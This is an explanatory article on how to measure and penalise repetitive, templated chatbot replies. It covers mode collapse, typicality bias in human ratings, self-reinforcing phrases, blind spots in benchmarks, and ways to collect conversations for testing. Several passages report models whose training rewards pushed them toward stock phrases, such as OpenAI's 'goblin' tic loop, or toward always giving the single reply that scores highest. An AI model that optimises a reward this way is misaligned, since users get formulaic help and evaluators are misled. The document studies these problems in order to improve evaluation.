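# Repetitive and Templated Chatbot Replies: How to Measure Them and Penalise Them in Evaluation

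## What repetitive replies are and why chatbots produce them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. A chatbot's replies are repetitive when they resemble one another more closely than the conversation requires. They may repeat an exact phrase, such as the same opening line in every reply, or reuse a template, which is a pattern of wording, grammar or structure filled in with new content. Each reply may be accurate and kind, so a reader may notice the problem only after seeing several.

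People who read many of these replies do object. A user of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, complained on Reddit of the "boring repetitive replies of literally every bot", according to the technology news site 404 Media. Futurism's *Don't Fall*, which summarised a WIRED story of May 2026, reports that Chinese users of ChatGPT turned one of its stock reassurances, "I will catch you steadily", into a meme, and that some drew the chatbot as a giant inflatable airbag. After OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to check its replies for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch.

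None of these accounts gives the share of users who mind repetition, and people who post complaints are not representative of all users. Many complaints are also too vague to act on. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, one user calls the app's newer model generic, which could mean that it repeats itself or only that it is dull. To measure the problem behind such a complaint, an evaluator has to specify where the similarity occurs and at what level of the text.

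### Where the likeness lies

The crudest repetition happens within a single reply. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) ran long conversations with speech chatbots that listen and talk at the same time. About six minutes into one conversation, the chatbot said "you go back to your normal life" three times in a row.

Cross-turn repetition is similarity between a chatbot's replies at different points in one conversation. Users can notice it in an hour-long conversation, but raters who see only one reply at a time will miss it. Cross-sample repetition is similarity between replies that the same model generates separately for the same prompt. A single user seldom sees it, though a teacher who receives thirty chatbot-written essays on one question might.

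Different models can also give similar replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, most of them since replaced, on 100 open-ended requests. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same line word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

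A finding about one of these places does not necessarily apply to another. In *Diversity in Dialogue Generation*, Stasaski (2022) distinguishes tests that collect one reply to each of many conversations from tests that collect many replies to one conversation. Neither kind follows a single conversation from one reply to the next. For example, fifty replies to the same opening prompt would not reveal whether a chatbot that varies its greetings starts every later reply with the same sentence.

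### The level at which replies repeat

Two short invented transcripts separate the levels. In both, a user reports a lost job, then poor sleep, then a dreaded interview.

| The user reports | Reply in transcript A | Reply in transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| A lost job | That sounds really hard. Have you tried making a plan? | Losing a job hurts. Making a weekly plan may help. |
| Poor sleep | That sounds really hard. Have you tried going to bed earlier? | Bad nights wear anyone down. An earlier bedtime could make a difference. |
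| A dreaded interview | That sounds really hard. Have you tried practising your answers? | Interviews are frightening. Rehearse your answers with a friend. |

The wording in A is repetitive. The three replies in A share seven of their ten or eleven words, while those in B share only the word "a".

Replies can repeat the same grammar even when their words differ. A puts the same kind of phrase after "Have you tried" every time. B's grammar varies more, since two of its replies end with a statement about what may help and the last ends with an instruction. Repeated grammar is common enough to be worth counting. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that, in news summaries, a score for recurring sequences of parts of speech (adjective, noun, verb and so on) revealed more differences between human and model text than any other score tested.

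Structure is the arrangement of a reply's parts, which in longer replies can include paragraphs, bulleted lists and a closing question. A and B have the same structure, since every reply in both is two short sentences, the first about the trouble and the second about the remedy.

In both transcripts the advice changes with the user's problem, from planning to bedtime to rehearsal, so neither chatbot repeats itself in meaning. The advice in A is also practically the same as in B.

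The last level is the conversational move, which is what a sentence does for the listener, such as validating, advising or asking. B is as repetitive as A at this level, despite its fresh wording, because every reply in both transcripts offers sympathy and then advice. The questions in A are advice phrased as questions, and neither chatbot asks what happened.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in real emotional-support conversations. They labelled the sentences of each reply with ten kinds of move and computed stickiness, the probability that a move used in one reply appears again in the next. Stickiness was 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, and 0.27 for human supporters. The models and the human supporters talked to different users. All three models have also long since been replaced,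 so the gap may be a different size for current chatbots.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and sampling means picking one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how much the choice varies. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often.

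The probabilities come from training, which first teaches the model to predict text and then, in post-training, to behave as an assistant. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), post-training begins with fine-tuning on ideal replies by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards replies that earn a high score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score replies. Similarly, an evaluation may use a model judge, a language model that rates or compares another model's replies.

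An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

### The "I don't know" problem in early dialogue systems

Repetitive replies are older than today's chatbots. In the mid-2010s, researchers began training neural networks on pairs of messages and replies, and the systems gave the same few safe answers to almost anything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they asked it what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was, its top answer each time was "I don't know." Replies such as "My name is Robert" ranked lower among its candidates.

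The system picked the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, maximising log p(T|S). Li and colleagues attributed the result partly to frequency. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, a high rate for one phrase, while each informative answer was rare. They instead maximised log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). The subtracted term, weighted by λ, lowers the score of replies that are probable whatever the message. On Twitter conversations, a version of this objective raised distinct-2, the number of different bigrams (runs of two words) divided by the total number of words, from 0.107 to 0.175.

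Researchers came to call this the diversity problem. Stasaski gives the example of an imaginary chatbot that replies "Okay." when a user mentions a promotion. Current chatbots say far more than that, but probability can still concentrate on a few replies.

### Narrow output distributions

Random sampling gives variety only if the model spreads its probability over many replies. Write q(y) for the probability of reply y to a given prompt. Two independent draws both produce y with probability q(y)², so the chance that they match is the sum over all possible replies:

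Σ q(y)²

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the collision probability, the chance that two independently sampled replies match, to explain why trained models repeat themselves. If a model has three possible replies with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If the three were equally likely, it would be 0.33. The collision probability can never fall below exp(−H), where H is the Shannon entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. In the first example, this minimum is about 0.53. Training that lowers the entropy therefore raises the minimum.

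The y in the formula can be a whole reply, an opening phrase or a conversational move, and the answer depends heavily on which one is used. In transcript A, all the openings match, but no two whole replies do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found a clear case of a narrow distribution in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Two metaphors picked at random from that pool would both mention a river about 65% of the time. These figures are not typical, because time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing against Jiang and colleagues, whose embedding-based evidence of sameness they thought had too weak a baseline (the similarity one would expect without the fault), but they did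 not dispute that the river metaphor was common.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few favoured ones, and much of it probably comes from post-training. Liu and colleagues measured how many different answers models gave over repeated attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The share of different answers fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. The people who rate training examples may also contribute, since they tend to favour familiar phrases.

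OpenAI traced its models' overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a particular reward. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, and the reward for that personality scored replies with either word higher than replies without them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions also rose in nearly the same proportion when the Nerdy instruction was absent. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some of the playful replies contained the tic, and the model began to produce the tic more often in training. Some of those outputs then became fine-tuning data, which made the tic more likely again.

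This account of repetition is seriously limited because the formula assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, as if each reply depended only on the prompt and not on earlier replies. In a conversation, a chatbot's probabilities also depend on the exchange so far, so they change from turn to turn. Using this history ought to help. Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy that uses it does at least as well as the best one that ignores it, because it can rule out answers that have already failed.

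Their own models did not behave that way. When a model trained on single attempts at maths problems failed a problem five turns in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of cases. If the answers were drawn independently and the problems were all alike, one wrong answer would need a probability of about 93% to produce that figure. Either the distribution of answers was extremely narrow or the earlier answer made the model more likely to repeat it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

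### Phrases that reinforce themselves

Other experiments do show that a phrase already in the text becomes likelier to recur. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence by hand in a model's input and measured the probability of each of its words recurring. With "I love oranges" already in the text, for example, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after the next "I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and additional copies raised it further until it levelled off.

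Sentences that were already probable rose in probability fastest, so repetition most strengthens the phrases that a narrow distribution favours. The model had 750 million parameters, which was small even for its time, and the copies were adjacent, whereas the user's messages separate a chatbot's replies in a conversation. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same effect in models of up to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start it. The usual explanation, as *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) summarises it, is that models learn in training to copy from their context, and smaller models fall back on copying more often.

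Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for copying across turns in models that carry out a task over many steps. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Tokens in a new reply drew heavily on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, as though those replies were worked examples to imitate. As the conversation grew, attention to the model's own replies rose, while attention to the user's input stayed about level.

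Attention weights alone do not establish a cause, but cutting back the history also helped. One model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 54.4 over eight tasks with the full history and 68.9 when the researchers periodically removed older turns. These scores measure task success and only indirectly reflect repetition. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a related pattern where a model's final answer stays close to its previous reply even when that reply was wrong.

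Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test in conversation. They inserted the previously unused word "purple" into the history of two speech chatbots and counted how often each chatbot said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often both chatbots said it. They then penalised recently used words and, in the same trial, changed how the chatbots store the start of a conversation. With both changes, the share of long runs that fell into repetition dropped from 90% to 2.5% in one chatbot and from 65% to none in the other. Speech chatbots of this kind break down far more readily than text chatbots, so the effect may not be the same size in text chatbots.

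A conversational partner can also keep a loop going. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other with no person involved, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps and stayed that way. Each model's repeated text was the other's next input.

Self-reinforcement easily explains transcript A. Once "That sounds really hard" is in the conversation history, the model is more likely to use it a second time, and even more likely to use it a third. Transcript B is harder to explain because its replies share almost no words. Either the model has a narrow range of moves for a user in distress, or it copies the structure of its earlier replies but not their wording. The attention patterns that Wan and colleagues found would fit copying of structure, but the controlled experiments tested only repeated words and sentences,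 not a move repeated in new words.

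## Why quality ratings miss repetition

A rater who saw only the second reply in transcript A, the one about poor sleep, would have no reason to mark it down for repetition. The reply offers sympathy and a sensible suggestion, and its fault is that it resembles the replies before and after it.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a chatbot gives ten near-identical replies in a conversation, and raters who see them separately give each one 4.5 out of 5. The chatbot's average is 4.5. Another chatbot gives ten replies that are just as good individually but differ in wording, structure and moves. Its average is also 4.5. If r(yᵢ) is the score of reply i, the average of n replies is

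[r(y₁) + r(y₂) + … + r(yₙ)] / n

Each term in the average contains a single reply. Repetition is a relation between replies, so measuring it requires terms that compare at least two, such as the similarity of yᵢ and yⱼ. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and the average uses none of them. More raters or prompts would make the figure of 4.5 more precise, but it would still be the same for both chatbots.

An average rating can also favour a repetitive chatbot. Suppose a chatbot can answer a distressed user in three ways, which would score 4.5, 4.4 and 4.3. It averages 4.4 if it uses each equally often, and 4.5 if it always uses the best one. Always using the top-scoring answer gives the highest average, however small its lead, so training that maximises this average also rewards repetition. The effect is weaker when the best answer depends on the user's message. Good advice usually varies with the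 message, but sympathy followed by advice suits a great many messages.

Asking raters to pick the better of two replies to the same message does not solve the problem, since each choice still concerns one turn. A rater who has read the whole conversation could mark a reply down for repeating an earlier one, so whether ratings catch repetition depends largely on how much of the conversation raters see.

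In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its value looks normal while the system is failing and no other signal reveals the problem. The blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has deployed it. Blindness to repetition is incidental by this definition, because anyone who has the ten replies can compare them. Bajaj also cites a case that Pandey reported in 2026 from a study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy differs from a human quality rating, but it also scores outputs one by one.

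### Whether raters prefer familiar text

The example of the two chatbots assumed that repetitive and varied replies score equally well. Repetitive ones might score better if people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and model the reward that raters give as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r_true is how well the reply does its task, and ε is noise. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, which has not yet been post-trained, assigns to the reply. If α is positive, raters who compare two equally useful replies tend to prefer the more probable one.

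To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each reply's typicality as its average log-probability per token under each of two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply whose advantage in typicality was one standard deviation above the mean was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be the more helpful of its pair than a reply whose advantage was one standard deviation below the mean.

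That is a sizeable effect, but one of two correct replies may still be clearer or more complete than the other, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to clear writing. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a justified preference for better replies.

Another test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem. Five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred reply in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and in one of the four datasets GPT-4 supplied the preferences rather than people.

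If the bias is real, it affects training as well as evaluation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally useful replies, the ideal trained model gives each one a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards replies that were already more likely. For example, if three equally useful replies have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting γ = 2 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and raises the collision probability from 0.46 to 0.65.

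The estimates of α cannot be used directly in this formula because they come from average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. The amount of sharpening in real chatbots therefore remains unknown. Post-training also does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example replies could leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

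Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined ratings and repetition in the same set of replies. For 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support, they collected 290 replies from 27 people with a background in psychology and 303 from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Five hundred online participants each rated the empathy of four to eight replies on a five-point scale, without knowing which came from models. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

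The researchers also labelled the phrases in every reply with ten kinds of move and looked for a sequence that would describe most of the models' replies. Their template opens with paraphrase and validation, sometimes after an expression of emotion, then alternates advice, information and paraphrase with further reassurance. It matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. They then tested it on replies to 1,000 other posts, where it matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer versions of the models and 6.4% of highly rated Reddit comments.

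On its own, a model's reply was about as varied as a human one. In the first set of posts, human replies contained 5.5 different moves on average, and the models' replies contained 5.1 to 5.5. The difference appears only when comparing replies with each other. Each model paraphrased the user in at least 97% of its replies, and none mentioned a similar experience of its own, which people did in 17% of their replies.

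This is good evidence that a set of replies can be both well liked and highly repetitive, but weaker evidence that people like the repetition, or even the template. The ratings compare writers, so the models' replies may have pleased people for other reasons. The researchers also built the template around the models' habits, which probably explains part of the gap in how often it matched.

Each participant saw at most eight replies, from a mixture of writers, and that is hardly enough to tire of a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable "after multiple interactions", but they did not follow any reader for that long.

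### Scoring as if one answer were best

Many open-ended requests have several equally good answers. If a reward model or model judge scores one of them slightly higher, a chatbot maximises its average score by giving that answer every time.

Jiang and colleagues collected unusually many human labels per item to test how well automatic scores track human opinion in such cases. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they sorted many models' replies into 15 clusters and picked one reply from each, so that raters would see real variety. Twenty-five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. They also made ten pairs of replies per request and had 25 people compare each pair, giving another 12,500 labels. With only three or so raters per item, as is common, an evaluator can hardly tell a mediocre reply from one that divides opinion.

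Over all 750 replies, the correlation with average human ratings was 0.330 for the scores of six reward models and 0.305 for those of two model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each used with two rubrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the replies in the same order as the human ratings did, and 0 would mean no relation. The probability that ordinary language models assigned to a reply had a slightly higher correlation with the human ratings, at 0.361. That fits the typicality hypothesis, though fluent replies may be both more probable and better.

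Jiang and colleagues then kept only replies of similar quality and found lower correlations, from which they concluded that the scoring models are less reliable on such replies. But restricting the range of quality can lower a correlation by itself. Suppose a scoring model's output equals the human rating plus random error. If the ratings have standard deviation σ and the error has standard deviation e, the correlation is

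ρ = σ / √(σ² + e²)

When an evaluator discards the best and worst replies, σ shrinks but e stays the same, so ρ falls even though the scoring model is as accurate as before. Similarly, a thermometer that is off by a few degrees can still be used to distinguish summer from winter, but it is much less useful for ranking the days of one week.

The table compares one set of results for the reward models with a rough calculation of this effect. The calculation assumes that human ratings follow a normal distribution and that each subset is the middle part of that distribution.

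| Share of replies kept | Observed correlation | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The narrower range could account for nearly all of the drop. The researchers chose these subsets from the pooled replies to all requests. When they instead chose the most similar replies within each request, the correlation for reward models fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.300 at the 40% level. Differences between requests probably kept the overall range wide there. The judges' correlation fell further, from 0.305 to 0.226.

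Results for the replies that raters disagreed on most depend on the measure of disagreement. Among the 30 most disputed replies by entropy, the correlation for reward models was −0.07. Among the 30 with the largest share of raters outside the majority, it was 0.38, higher than for the full set. Chance alone can easily shift a correlation over 30 items by 0.2, so neither figure is reliable. The judge models are also old, and current ones may agree more closely with human ratings.

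Relying on these scores can be a problem even if they are no less accurate for similar replies. An error that doesn't matter when one reply is much better can decide the order when two are equally good. If the error consistently favours a certain style, replies in that style will keep ranking above equally good ones.

### What long-conversation benchmarks score

Users would encounter repetition in long conversations, but most recent benchmarks built around such conversations test memory. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these, including LoCoMo, CUPID, HorizonBench and ANCHOR, and adds a benchmark of its own.

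| Benchmark | Material | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Very long generated conversations | Answers to questions about what someone said earlier |
| CUPID | Histories in which a preference holds in only one context | Identifying the earlier context that matters to a request |
| HorizonBench | Histories in which the user's preferences change | Choosing the current preference over the old one |
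| ANCHOR | 2,008 conversations with 27 personas | Whether an AI companion stays in character, and recall of the user's state |
| RealCompanion | 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion | Descriptions of the user, retrieval of earlier messages, content of replies, answers to questions |

None of the tasks in the table requires checking whether the chatbot's replies are too alike. A chatbot could open every message with the same sentence and lose nothing on LoCoMo if its answers were right. It might even score higher on a consistency test, since a character that always talks the same way is easy to recognise.

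RealCompanion comes closest to penalising a repeated move. One of its measures is how often a model brings up the past when the user's message does not call for it. Behnam and colleagues found that models did this 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the prompt labelled earlier messages as "memories". This measure would penalise a companion that mentioned the user's old job in every reply, but not one that validated the user's feelings in every reply. The data could support a test of repeated moves because it includes the companion's replies over up to 120 days. It is less suitable for counting repeated phrases because the researchers reworded every message to protect users' privacy.

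Methods for training chatbots on long conversations have a similar gap. In *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a system to decide what to remember, using a reward that a language model assigns to each reply separately. They evaluate the results with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare each reply with a reference reply, and with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

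MAUVE can detect a loss of variety. On one dataset, two of the systems that Ke and colleagues tested scored 47.3 and 47.7 on BERTScore, but 46.0 and 61.7 on MAUVE. This does not prove that the lower-scoring system repeated itself, because the two measures have different scales and MAUVE responds to much besides repetition. MAUVE also normally pools texts from many conversations. If a chatbot used ten openings equally often overall but only one in each conversation, the pool would look varied.

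A memory benchmark can reasonably leave out style, but a high score on it does not prove that a chatbot is good to talk to for an hour. A rubric that rates engagingness might catch some repetition if the rater reads the whole conversation, but a low mark would not show whether the chatbot was repetitive, dull or unhelpful.

### Good replies and heavy exposure

There is a reasonable case for leaving quality ratings as they are. A person who writes about a bereavement and receives one warm, well-organised reply is no worse off because thousands of strangers received similar ones. The participants in the empathy study rated those replies highly and were well placed to judge them, so an evaluator who lowered the ratings afterwards would be overruling them.

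Variety is also hard to rate because people disagree about taste. When 25 people split over which of two mottos is better, a chatbot that produces both will please more of them than one that always produces the favourite. This is a reason for variety across users, but a much weaker one for variety within a conversation, where the single user may have found a style that suits them.

A broader defence is that the prose is fine and people tire of it because they read so much of it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 1*, mentions a reader who was impressed by the first story from Anthropic's model Fable, then noticed that it kept writing similar ones. He adds that most human authors do the same. An analysis in Scientific American of chatbot texts about diabetes supports this comparison, because each chatbot had a recognisable style, much as a person does. A sample of Gemini's texts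 had a stylistic distance of 0.84 from Gemini's writing as a whole and 1.45 from ChatGPT's.

The same point weakens some comparisons between models and people. In the empathy study, each model's replies came from one source, while the human replies came from 27 hired writers in the first set and from Reddit commenters in the second. Any group of writers will probably look more varied than one writer. The hired writers produced 10 to 17 replies each, so a fairer test would compare each model with each writer separately.

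Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that, compared with paraphrases of the same text, frontier models overuse several constructions that are harder to read, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and relative clauses with "that" left out. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversation and differed between models. A careful rater could mark down these faults on first reading, because they appear within a single reply. Typicality bias should favour common word sequences, so the overuse of rare ones suggests that current models may have habits the bias does not explain.

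Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a preprint about epanorthosis, in which a writer corrects a plain statement into a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Its early evidence suggests that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. A reader who is tired of the figure may be reacting to real overuse or to having seen it many times that week, and a rating of a single sentence cannot show which.

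### Where the penalty belongs

If the harm comes from heavy exposure, it depends on how many similar replies a person reads. This is a reason to penalise repetition, but outside the single-reply rating. The evaluator can leave each reply's quality score unchanged and score repetition separately, across the whole conversation or, for cross-sample repetition, across the whole set of samples.

Penalising individual replies for repetition causes practical problems. In the example of the ten near-identical replies, an evaluator could cut each score from 4.5 to 3.5. The repetitive chatbot would then correctly rank below the varied one, but its results would look the same as those of a chatbot that gave ten different mediocre replies. The two chatbots would need quite different fixes. The cut would also lower the first reply's score, even though that reply repeated nothing.

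In a conversation, the evaluator could avoid that last problem by penalising only the later replies, since each of them resembles an earlier one. Samples drawn separately have no such order. If ten answers to one prompt all compare time to a river, the evaluator can't identify any one of them as the copy and can only penalise the set as a whole.

Faults visible in a single reply, such as a needlessly difficult sentence, should still lower that reply's quality score. An evaluator who also counts them as repetition when they recur should expect some overlap between the two scores. Scoring repetition separately also takes more work because it requires whole conversations, which a collection of single rated replies does not contain.

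## Collecting conversations to test

An evaluator can send one prompt to a chatbot many times or follow one conversation through many turns. Repeating a prompt is cheaper and easier to control, but it measures only repetition across separate replies to that prompt.

### Many samples or one conversation

Suppose a chatbot has three equally likely openings for its first reply, so two separate samples match with probability 1/3. In a conversation, the second reply also depends on the first. If q₁(y) is the probability that the first reply uses opening y, and q₂(y | y) is the probability that the second reply uses it again, the chance that the two replies match is

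Σ q₁(y) q₂(y | y)

If using an opening once raises its probability to 0.9, the chance that the next reply matches is 0.9. Sampling one prompt repeatedly can also overstate repetition between turns. A chatbot that starts 80% of its first replies identically looks repetitive across samples, even if it never uses an opening twice in a row within a conversation. Sampling one prompt cannot measure q₂, because the history never includes the chatbot's own reply.

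In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more honest or compassionate. They chose the settings for each method by testing single replies, which had to stay coherent. But in conversations of 5 and 10 turns, the methods differed in how much the model repeated its earlier replies. It repeated them most under the simplest method, which applies the same adjustment everywhere.

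### Logs and paid testers

Long conversations can come from four sources.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Privacy | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real users | Low if the logs exist | Highest | Users reveal personal details | Late turns come only from users who stayed |
| Paid testers | About $11 for seven turns | Real people, but on a task set for a study | Testers can consent and avoid personal matters | Testers have little at stake |
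| Simulated user | Under 3% of the cost of testers | Too polite, wordy and uniform | Few concerns, unless a real user's profile guides it | May loop and draw the chatbot in |
| Replay | Only the chatbot's replies | Real messages that may no longer fit | Same as the recording | Hides self-reinforcement |

Public logs such as WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, are the easiest place to start, but filtering shrinks them quickly. Zhan and colleagues searched WildChat and a smaller collection for emotional-support conversations and kept 322, with about five chatbot replies each. Logs also cover only the chatbots in use at the time, so evaluators cannot use them to test a new one before release.

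For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues selected 1,000 real conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. Some included details about other people, such as the past clients and coworkers mentioned by users seeking help with job applications. An evaluator should remove such details before showing a log to raters, but leave the chatbot's other wording unchanged so that raters can still see repeated phrases.

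Some users also abandon a conversation and start a new one, as Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in WildChat in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. If repetition drives people away, the longest logs will contain less of it than they would if everyone had stayed.

Paid testers can talk to any chatbot the evaluator chooses. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues paid 107 people $20 an hour to work with nine models on maths problems or documents. They collected 909 conversations for about $10,000, or $11 each. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes, so a 20-turn conversation might cost $30. The testers chose their own problem or topic, because assigning one at random tends to produce shallow conversations. Even so, a tester who picks a topic from a list is unlikely to care about it as much as a user who has just lost a job and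 wants to talk about it.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person. Simulated users make long conversations affordable to collect, but current ones differ from people in ways that matter for measuring repetition.

The real users in Liu and colleagues' collection wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six simulated users built by prompting general models averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, and they praised the chatbot more often. A seventh, UserLM, trained on real users' messages, averaged 90 words and was closer to people on most measures, but it needed a filter to stop it from repeating its own earlier messages word for word. Another simulator began every message with "Okay", which the researchers removed automatically.

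*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with human behaviour and judgement, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulators did worst on communication style, and more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

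It is hard to predict whether these faults raise or lower measured repetition. A user who sends the same kind of cheerful message every turn invites the same kind of reply, but a wordy user gives the chatbot more new material to respond to than a real person who types "ok and then?"

Tighter control helps with some of this. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) splits the simulated user's work into steps. One model interprets the chatbot's reply, fixed rules determine what the user should do next, and a model writes the message. In a small audit, human annotators flagged only 5.8% of the resulting conversations as template-like. But the rules were written for tasks with a definite outcome, and a conversation about grief would be harder to plan this way.

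### What replay hides

In replay, the chatbot answers each turn of a recorded conversation, with the recorded replies as context instead of its own earlier ones. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) classifies this as static evaluation because the model's reply has no effect on later turns. Every chatbot gets identical input, which makes comparisons easy to reproduce.

This fault makes replay unsuitable for measuring cross-turn repetition. If a chatbot opens its first reply with "That sounds really hard", replay removes the phrase before the second turn, so its presence can't make the chatbot more likely to repeat it. The lost effect may be large. In one example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeating a short sentence raised the probability of its last word from 0.03 to almost 1. Zhan and colleagues left replayed replies out of their comparison of models and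 people for this reason.

Recorded replies can also influence the replies being tested. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for models that call software functions, warns that later replies may conform to the style of the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues measured a related effect on task success, using scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model answered the final turn of the passing model's conversation, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When the passing model answered the final turn of the failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4%. No result changed when models were given their own conversation history. A chatbot tested on a recording of a varied human conversation may therefore look more varied than it is.

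A milder form of replay reuses the recorded user's messages but keeps the chatbot's own replies in the history. This allows self-reinforcement, but the user cannot react to the new replies. A slightly different first reply can make the recorded follow-ups meaningless, according to *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, reusing only the user's messages still changed about half of the results. The method is safest when the messages make sense on their own, as Huang and colleagues found 36.4% of user turns in real conversations did.

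This milder form is also useful as an experimental control. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues replayed users' messages to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." Task scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test for repetition, an evaluator could run the same messages once with the chatbot's replies intact and once with neutral filler, then compare how closely the late replies resemble the early ones. The difference would be a net effect, because the filler prevents the chatbot from copying its earlier replies but also from seeing what it should avoid repeating.

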